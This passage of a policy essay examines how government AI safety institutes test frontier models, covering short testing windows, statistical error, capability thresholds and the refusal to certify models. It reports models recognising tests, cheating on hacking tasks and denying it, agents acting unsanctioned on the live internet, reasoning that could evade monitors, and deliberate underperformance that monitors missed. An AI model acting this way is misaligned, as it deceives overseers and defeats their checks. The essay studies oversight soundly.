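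Some outsiders think the testing time is too short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety documents, complains in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days. According to miclchen, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time. Anthropic reportedly gave UK AISI no time to test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing.

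### What testers would do with more time

The Sonnet report describes several cases in which testers nearly missed something the model could do. US AISI and UK AISI first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults in their own software and fixed those they found before running the full set. Even so, UK AISI discovered after the full run that a programming tool had been timing out and that the model had not received the name of the computer it was supposed to attack. Performance rose when the testers fixed both faults, so the earlier scores had partly reflected problems with UK AISI's software.

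With o1, the model caused the problems. Some remained after the full run, so US AISI and UK AISI went back to the practice tasks and then repeated the full run. A team with only three days might have had to publish the first set of results.

Testers mainly need more time to try different approaches, each of which takes skilled people time to build and debug. US AISI let each model send up to 100 messages per attempt on its hacking challenges. When it counted only the successes that came within 50 messages, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than one percentage point, so letting the same agent run for longer would probably have added little. UK AISI tried only one agent design, did not specialise it for particular tasks, and thought that other designs might do better.

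Testers could also work alongside the model. Sonnet failed one apprentice-level network task in all ten automated attempts. A UK AISI tester then worked through the task with it and found that it could discover every device on the network and form a correct plan, but could not carry out the plan even with help. This finding is much more informative than a score of zero because it suggests how close the model is to succeeding and which skill is missing. It also makes the failure better evidence that the model really lacks the ability.

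US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they could reach "more robust conclusions" with longer tests, greater resources, more agent designs and monitoring of the model after its release. No pre-release test can include that monitoring. UK AISI says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit the most that a well-motivated attacker would get out of a model. It also advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, which are the easiest tests to fit into a few days.

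### What 40 exercises and ten attempts can show

Having few tasks limits what a test can show, just as short access does. On US AISI's 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 (32.5 percent) and the best reference models solved 14 (35 percent). The testers reported that this difference was smaller than their measurement error.

The usual measure of this error is the standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar challenges. For a share $p$ of $N$ challenges it is

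$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{40}} \approx 0.074,$$

or about 7.4 percentage points, three times the gap between the models. The results for individual challenges show how little the gap means. Each of the two reference models that solved 14 had solved one challenge that Sonnet never solved, and had done so in only one attempt out of ten. If that attempt had gone wrong, the models would have tied. Measured by the average success rate per attempt, the order even reverses, with Sonnet at 26.5 percent and the best reference model at 25.8.

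Suppose a government set a limit under which a model passes only if it can solve fewer than 40 percent of challenges like these. Sonnet's score is 7.5 percentage points below that limit, or about one standard error. A model whose true rate was exactly 40 percent would still solve 13 or fewer of 40 challenges about one time in five, so the testers could not responsibly announce a pass. They could not responsibly fail o1 either, because it solved 18 challenges, which is only two or three too many to pass.

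But this holds only if the limit concerns hacking ability in general. If the standard were "solves fewer than 16 of these 40 challenges", Sonnet would have met it, just as a learner passes a driving test on the day's route even if they might have failed on another. The institutes could already issue such verdicts, but people would read them as statements about hacking ability, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen challenges, which in this case are public.

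Adding challenges would help more here than extending the testing period. To put the limit two standard errors above Sonnet's score, US AISI would have needed about 156 challenges instead of 40. Testers can write or collect challenges before they get access to a model, so short access doesn't fully excuse a score too imprecise to compare with a limit.

The uncertainty is larger still when a test consists of a single task, as with The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Suppose a model fails such a task in all ten attempts. To find the highest true success rate that is still compatible with this at 95 percent confidence, one looks for the rate $p$ at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

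$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26.$$

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time can therefore look incapable in a test of ten attempts. The table below gives the corresponding ranges for some published results. The first and last rows give one-sided limits because every attempt in those tests ended the same way.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it at 95 percent confidence |
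|---|---|
| 0 of 10 attempts | 0 to 26 percent |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 on The Last Ones) | 0.3 to 45 percent |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 7 to 65 percent |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 78 to 100 percent |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If a model's true success rate is 5 percent, about 60 percent of ten-attempt tests would record no successes and miss the ability. An attacker who made 50 attempts would still have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers would need 299 attempts without a success. For a simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours, that many attempts would require a lot of computing, though perhaps not an impossible amount for a government.

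Kimi K3's range lies mostly inside Mythos Preview's, so the counts of completed attacks alone don't show which model is better. UK AISI gets more information from the same attempts by recording how far each one went. It reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. UK AISI recommends this partial credit because it can show how close a model is to a level it has not yet reached.

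All these ranges assume that the prompts and tools stay the same. US AISI and UK AISI warn that their error bars leave out how the results might change with a different agent design. A calculated upper limit of 26 percent therefore applies to the model with these testers' tools and may not hold for someone with better ones.

### Models that recognise a test or break its rules

So far, the errors have mostly made models look less able than they are, which the argument for treating scores as lower bounds requires. Two further problems appeared in 2025 and 2026. A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, and it may get a good score by breaking the rules.

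A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the testers want to know how it will behave. UK AISI considers predicting behaviour a "significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do, because a model with an opportunity to misbehave may or may not take it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if a developer used them as research assistants. A second AI model played the user and invented the results of the tested model's actions, to make the situation resemble real work inside a company.

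The testers found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. These figures count only written mentions, and a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

Souly and colleagues worked to make the simulation convincing. When they used it for ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the results from records of real programming work at UK AISI. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell simulated records from real ones, perhaps because such situations are unusual, since companies rarely ask an assistant to help change its own values.

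There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals that it is in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company as finding modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects otherwise. The model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than in a test. Or its suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. Testers could not find out which explanation is right by running the same test for more days.

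Rule-breaking can push a score in the opposite direction. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, meaning that the model went outside the task's scope or took a forbidden shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

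| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats the cheating rates it found as minimums, since that model may have missed some cases. The rates did not clearly rise or fall with the tested model's ability.

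An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and the testers miss it. UK AISI therefore reads through the records behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. But scores are especially vulnerable under the common practice of counting an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a model tried to cheat in one run in ten, there would be an average of one such attempt per exercise, and a single undetected success would be enough to count the exercise as solved. A score that includes such a success is no longer a lower bound on ability, so the seemingly safe step from $s \ge T$ to $a \ge T$ also fails.

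Testers can't quickly find cheating by asking the models about it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when UK AISI questioned them afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87 percent of its cheating. Testers therefore have to check the models' actions, and a short access period may not leave enough time for that. UK AISI warns that pressure to move fast could make it difficult to do the checks needed for a high-confidence result. It points to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheating significantly affected.

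UK AISI had a more serious case a few days after that warning. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). They directed some of this activity at real people and organisations, though UK AISI knew of no resulting harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers were trying to measure ability, with some safety filters off and the internet available. They instead learned something about the agents' behaviour.

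### Verdicts that a short test still allows

Limited testing time gives the institutes a good reason not to call a model safe, but no comparable reason to avoid calling one unsafe. Once testers have checked that a success is genuine, they don't need a longer test to show that the model has the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in 12 out of 12 attempts, which leaves little doubt that it could do so. GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its exercise, and that remains true whether or not another month of testing would have produced more such attacks.

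The institutes could correctly reply that a proven ability is not a proven danger, but that reason has nothing to do with testing time. A better reply is that publishing only "unsafe" verdicts would mislead people. They would take an institute's silence about other models as a pass, and a model barely tested in three days would seem to have been fully examined. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing how many days it had, which kinds of test it ran and which it left out. Some readers would still ignore these details, as they may ignore the present disclaimers.

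It could also give a verdict and state how confident it is. Developers already do this. In its system card for o1, OpenAI wrote that it believed the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but that this assessment was "limited by what we can test". The company had no classified information to test with. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and chose the model's protections accordingly. As with the institutes' tests, a model's failure in these companies' tests doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. The companies accept the risk of being wrong because they have to decide whether to release the model.

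The institutes might reply that developers have far longer than a week with a model, and that nobody knows how to measure the abilities that testers have missed. The standard error covers the choice of exercises, but no formula accounts for a better agent that someone builds later. A verdict of "95 percent confident that the model is below the limit" would therefore be more precise than any tester could justify.

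Testers can express confidence without a number, by saying which way the evidence points without claiming that it settles the matter. Before the release of Opus 4.5, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI concluded that their tests gave "initial evidence against" an early version having tendencies that would lead it to sabotage safety research. They reached this cautious judgement despite limited testing and models that sometimes suspected a test. They also explained how they could be wrong. They had tried only a limited set of scenarios, and the model might misbehave only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it, or wait for some other trigger. Their judgement falls well short of a verdict on whether Anthropic should release the model.

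Finally, an institute could delay its verdict until it had done more testing. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI said they planned further, more extensive tests after release, as far as their agreements with developers allowed. A verdict months later would come too late to affect the launch, but it could still help a hospital or bank decide whether to use the model.

One objection to waiting for a careful verdict is that the product keeps changing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) drew on interviews with dozens of specialists and warned that small changes to a product built on a model can have unpredictable effects and may override its safety features. A verdict on one version might therefore mislead people who use a later one. The think tank compared this to a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one model and the public gets another.

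The objection is much weaker for an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro can keep the same parameters for years, and the developer can't withdraw them or limit how long an institute studies them. Others may modify their own copies, but a finding about the original would remain valid. CAISI had no release deadline when it assessed this model, and it still gave no verdict. UK AISI also gave none in May 2024 for models that were already public.

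## Who sets the thresholds and who says they were crossed

Another possible reason for the missing verdicts is that nobody has told the testers how much ability is too much.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking concerns flaws that nobody has found yet and complete attacks on well-defended targets. The company also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different one it remembered.

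Before a score can count as crossing a threshold, someone has to pick a harm, such as a terrorist releasing a virus, and work out the steps that lead to it. They have to find a step that stops most would-be attackers today but that a model could help them get past. Then they need tests of that kind of help, and have to decide which results would show that the model can give it. UK AISI calls the work on paths to harm "risk modelling" and writes that without it, nobody can translate test results into risk assessments.

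A threshold also needs a consequence for crossing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal in which, once a measure of danger reaches its limit, the developer's protections have to reach a matching level, and the developer pauses if they can't.

### How OpenAI turns biology scores into a finding

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons show how many choices go into setting a threshold and testing for it. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI assumes that the main thing novices lack is laboratory skill, especially the practical know-how that rarely appears in print. It therefore tests whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong, and bases each test's cut-off on how well human experts do.

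| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cut-off on three of the four tests and treats the model as High as a precaution. It counts refusals as correct answers because it has trained the model to decline some of these questions, so a refusal may hide knowledge. This choice is sensible and strict, but without it Astra would have been above the cut-off on only two tests. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people might still change its conclusion.

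The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI has four tests for this, three of them new. It writes that setting a cut-off for each new test "is difficult", and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below all four cut-offs. It came closest on the older test, where the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. If the cut-off had been 0.500, the same score would have been above it.

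An institute that publishes only the scores leaves all these choices to the reader. A newspaper reader who learns that a model got 48 percent on a set of troubleshooting questions can't tell from that score that only about a fifth of the experts scored above 36.4 percent, or how the questions relate to weapons.

### The thresholds that governments planned

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Britain and the United States, and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on thresholds of their own. They planned to identify, with companies and academics, the thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without appropriate precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France ("The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024).

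The ministers named two kinds of dangerous ability. A model might "meaningfully assist" people outside any government in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. But they did not say how much of either ability would be too much. "Meaningfully assist" could mean saving a trained chemist an afternoon or making a weapon possible for someone who would otherwise fail. The ministers also listed other factors that may affect the risk but that a capability test does not measure, such as a model's safeguards, the product it is part of and how many people it reaches.

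The day before, 16 companies had signed voluntary commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to assess whether its models had crossed them, and to publish a safety framework explaining both. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the risk below a threshold. Home governments would have a say in the thresholds, and companies would consider the results of outside tests, both "as appropriate". Under the commitments, a government institute's results are therefore an input to the company's own assessment.

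Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe. Even if countries had set their thresholds, companies would still have decided whether to release a model.

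UK AISI had a more exact plan. In its first year, it began to identify capability thresholds based on its risk modelling. It wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and "clearly define in advance" which results it would consider above that threshold. Its staff could then have used the scores alone to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute was working with companies, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds".

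Neither institute appears to have published such a list since. In December 2025 UK AISI was assessing models against the developers' thresholds, and a year later the prime minister's office was still promising details of proposed international standards. The American government's threshold, a benchmark that comes from a 2026 executive order, is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models are above it.

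UK AISI's plan hints at why this work is slow. Detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Testers can't safely let a model try to cause a disaster, so they use harmless substitute tasks and then have to show that success on these predicts success at the real thing. A model that does badly in one area of hacking may do well in another, so the tests have to cover the whole path to harm.

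Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used for its High threshold in hacking, because they had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models. A government that fixed its cut-offs in 2024 would have had to replace the tests by now. It could still have a threshold, though, just as OpenAI kept its definition of what counts as dangerous when it replaced its tests.

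### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September it stated that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it released the model.

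A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" systems are those with strong protections.

The company's experts tested this by giving Astra the source code of widely used software and telling it to break in. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12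 hours.

Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This evidence does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", and its own experts' tests covered one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid precautions could have cited Irregular's results to argue that the model had not reached the threshold. OpenAI instead chose the finding that required more precautions and, by OpenAI's account, delayed parts of the model's development and release. This suggests that OpenAI was honest, although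 claiming unmatched hacking ability also advertises the model.

In the system card, OpenAI also finds that Astra is High in biology and chemistry and below High in its ability to improve AI systems. Anthropic publishes similar findings. It concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, like Opus 5, had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the one for new weapons, CB-2. It also gave a risk rating of "low" for misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

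Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" in the same announcement that it used to call the model Critical. The company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and its leadership made the decision. OpenAI gives the public a summary of that report and withholds details such as those that might help attackers. Outsiders therefore have a harder time checking that Astra is safe enough to release than checking that it is dangerous.

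### What UK AISI found and what OpenAI concluded

The system card also includes results from UK AISI on whether people can supervise Astra by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Developers use a second AI model, the monitor, to read the reasoning and raise an alarm if the first model seems to be planning something forbidden. The monitor is of little use if the first model can think without writing or can control what it writes.

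UK AISI found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning and at following rules about how to reason. Without any written reasoning, Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. When UK AISI told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent. In long hacking exercises, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that users normally see were missing, which could undermine any monitor that relies on them.

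UK AISI concluded from this that Astra has abilities that "could enable it to evade monitoring". It added that it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors, and that it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It had also not managed to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it noted that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems before.

Evading human oversight is one of the two dangers that the ministers named in Seoul. If their wording were a threshold, UK AISI's finding would nearly amount to a verdict that Astra had crossed it. Because there is no threshold, the finding had no fixed consequence, and it was up to OpenAI to decide how to respond.

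UK AISI supplied some of the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI agreed that it is. In its own tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out small acts of sabotage and hide them. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning often missed the sabotage, while a specialised monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly all of it. OpenAI judged the problem tolerable and decided to release Astra, mainly because it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

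One of OpenAI's results also casts some doubt on its threshold findings. When the company told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that checked its reasoning flagged fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI admits it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. The test doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but OpenAI's finding that the model is not Critical in biology depends on low scores, which are evidence of inability only if the model was performing as well as it could. A government that published its own cut-offs would face the same problem.

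### Judges of their own models

There is a good case for letting developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they know its safeguards and release plan, can change both, and have to act on the result. In the Seoul statement, the ministers reaffirmed the "particular responsibility of developers" for safety, and Ilott and Leung call the companies "ultimately responsible" for their models. Even if UK AISI announced that a model had crossed a threshold, it could not make the developer add safeguards.

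The developer writes the threshold, picks the tests, sets the cut-offs and may change any of them. OpenAI says it expects to change its methods and thresholds in biology as it learns more. It replaced two of its tests for the Critical threshold around the time of Astra's release. OpenAI chose to publish Astra's results on the old tests too, and the model was far below both cut-offs. Without those results, readers would not know that the change made no difference this time.

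Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how much the published frameworks commit companies to, scoring those of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it will tolerate, and the thresholds often depend on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Some revisions to the frameworks had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

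The scores compare companies with an ideal that Stelling and colleagues took from earlier work on risk management. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would still reach only 54 percent, and the researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. But the finding about vague wording matters here regardless of the exact scores, because if outsiders can't tell from a framework what would count as crossing a threshold, they can't catch a developer that ignores one.

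Lawmakers have nonetheless based rules on these frameworks. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In California, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A developer under such a law gives the state more to enforce if it writes precise thresholds.

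The Astra case partly supports both views. OpenAI was strict with itself in judging how dangerous the model was, which counts against the suspicion that developers will always find their models harmless. But it had the most to gain from a favourable answer when it judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the public has to rely mostly on the company's own account of that judgement.

An institute could help by saying whether it thinks a model has crossed the developer's published threshold. It could do this without taking responsibility for the risk or having thresholds of its own. For example, UK AISI has published Astra's success against the simulated network Zero Energy, a result that bears on OpenAI's definition of Critical. It could have added whether it considers this an attack on a hardened target in OpenAI's sense. METR also has no power over releases, but it states conclusions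 about the models it evaluates, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 despite the model's cheating.

The lack of agreed thresholds therefore explains why the institutes have no standard of their own to apply, but not why they don't publish findings on whether a model has crossed its developer's thresholds. Vague definitions would make some of these findings debatable, and an institute would need access to tests that a developer keeps private. Where the cut-offs are numbers, as in OpenAI's biology tests, an institute could give a second opinion fairly easily.

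Models from other developers would be harder to judge this way. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments. CAISI could still have compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, but would have had to explain why one company's thresholds should apply to another's model.

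## Why the institutes refuse to certify models

UK AISI would probably not have certified models even if there had been agreed thresholds. In February 2024, it ruled out calling any model safe. At the time, it had about two dozen researchers and had not yet published its first technical blog post.

### The policy of 2024

On 9 February 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), explained how it would choose and test models. It wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It said this was because safety testing is a young science with virtually no established standards of best practice.

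UK AISI also limited its own responsibility. It gives developers feedback without "any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", so a company that releases a model after a test finds no problems can't easily blame the testers if the model later does harm. It added that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. It called itself a "secondary check" and compared its tests to an early warning system.

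A few days later, the trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the tests were not meant to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". UK AISI's policy had ruled out only "safe", but the institute added "unsafe" in a May 2024 blog post. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the results do not label systems as either "in any formal capacity", which leaves open what an informal label might mean.

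In October 2024 UK AISI explained its refusal to certify models. It defined certification as confident assurance that a particular system is safe, and its "sense" was that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to provide this. That reason may stop applying as the science matures. A month later, Ilott and Leung wrote more categorically that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. They said the purpose of the tests is to give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

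UK AISI can do without verdicts partly because it mainly serves ministers, who can ask the testers what a hacking score means and combine it with secret intelligence about attackers. A hospital choosing a model can do neither, so it would benefit much more from a verdict.

UK AISI also hopes to reassure the public, and wrote in the October post that independent testers can support public confidence by checking companies' safety claims. If a company claimed that its model refuses 99 percent of a list of harmful requests, the institute could confirm or reject that claim without judging the model as a whole. The policy therefore seems to allow UK AISI to vouch for specific claims, even though it has ruled out certifying that a model is safe overall.

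The disclaimers that US AISI joined in late 2024 included a version of NIST's routine statement that naming a commercial product does not mean endorsing it. This rule stops companies from quoting a mention as praise, but it doesn't stop NIST from certifying products. Since 1995, NIST and the Canadian government have run a programme in which accredited laboratories test encryption products against a published standard, and the two governments certify those that meet it. NIST warns that even these certificates do not imply endorsement. An American agency can therefore certify a product without endorsing it, as long as there is a standard to test it against.

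### Why an official "safe" could do harm

The passages above suggest an argument that UK AISI never states in full. People would rely on an official statement that a model is safe, and many would never read its limits. Current tests can't justify that much reliance. If the model then caused serious harm, the public would blame the institute as well as the developer. The institute should therefore not make the statement.

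The claim that people would rely too much on a certificate is plausible. When Illinois passed an AI law in July 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* that companies would have to "prove their most powerful systems are safe" before release. The law actually requires yearly audits of whether a company follows the law's requirements and its own safety plan. If professional journalists can mistake an audit of procedures for a proof of safety, many people would surely overestimate an actual government certificate.

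But an imperfect label isn't necessarily harmful, because it can still be informative. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and that an institute's tests find six of them, with no false alarms. The institute calls the other 94 models safe and is wrong about four. A model labeled safe then has about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent for a model picked at random.

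A safety label does harm when it leads people to drop their own precautions. A bank's own checks might catch eight of ten dangerous models, while the label catches six. If the bank relies on the label alone, four dangerous models get through instead of two. A small firm that never checked anything benefits, because four get through instead of ten. A bank that uses the label and keeps its checks is at least as safe as before. Whether false reassurance outweighs the benefit therefore depends on how many careful users would relax their own checks, and UK AISI's policy statements contain no estimate of this.

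The way UK AISI chooses models would make a certificate even more misleading. It can't test every released model, so it selects those it thinks most likely to have harmful abilities, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and how many people will have access. If it certified the ones that did well, the label would appear only on models it had suspected of being dangerous. A buyer might then think a small, harmless model was worse because it had no label.

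Whether a model is safe also depends on how it is used. A model that is good enough for drafting letters may be a bad source of medical advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that UK AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance of safety, and proposed that it work with sector regulators to test AI systems for particular contexts. Verdicts would then be more meaningful, but each model would need many of them, and most would have little to do with the weapons and hacking risks on which UK AISI concentrates.

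### Marketing and lawsuits

Developers could use a government pass in their advertising. They already benefit from being tested. OpenAI, for example, presented the serious flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent as a success for cooperation.

However, this also weakens the case for refusing certificates. Customers who read that a government tested a model before release may assume that it passed, and few of them will see a disclaimer in a separate technical report. A certificate with a clear scope and expiry date might mislead them less than a statement that testing took place. The institutes avoid officially endorsing that assumption by withholding certificates, but they don't stop customers from making it.

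Legal liability may be another reason for the institutes' caution, although UK AISI's policy doesn't mention lawsuits. Courts have ruled on comparable certificates for boats and aircraft. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the buyers of an English fishing boat had relied on a government safety certificate that was based on a mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the department owed them no duty for their financial loss, because the certificate was meant to protect people at sea, not to guide buyers. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), however, the same court held that an aircraft inspector and the association that certified the plane owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash.

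The American government is better protected. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims that officials had been negligent in certifying an airliner in which a fire killed most of those on board. It held that the law protects the government's discretionary choices, including how thoroughly to inspect. These cases suggest that a company that bought a disappointing model would be unlikely to win a claim against an institute, though someone physically hurt in Britain would have a better chance. None of the cases concerned software, and it would be hard to prove that a certificate, rather than the person who misused the model, caused an attack.

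Political blame is probably the bigger worry. After a disaster involving a certified model, a minister would have to explain to Parliament why the government had called it safe. But an institute that had published only scores would also face blame, since critics would ask why it had seen the danger and not said so plainly.

### California gave up on certifying models

A certificate may also protect the developer from lawsuits by people its model has harmed. California legislators considered writing such protection into law in SB 813, whose successive summaries appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year periods. These bodies would have certified the safety of AI models and applications and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over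 an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. To win, the plaintiff would have had to overcome that presumption.

A later draft dropped this plan but still included standards for models themselves. According to a California State Assembly analysis, auditors would have assessed whether a system met the legal minimum and, under separate "advanced safety standards", whether it substantially exceeded that minimum.

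The bill no longer contained either idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how private auditors can become "independent verification organizations". The state will approve these auditors but will not approve models. Auditors must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but the audits defined in the law cover the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

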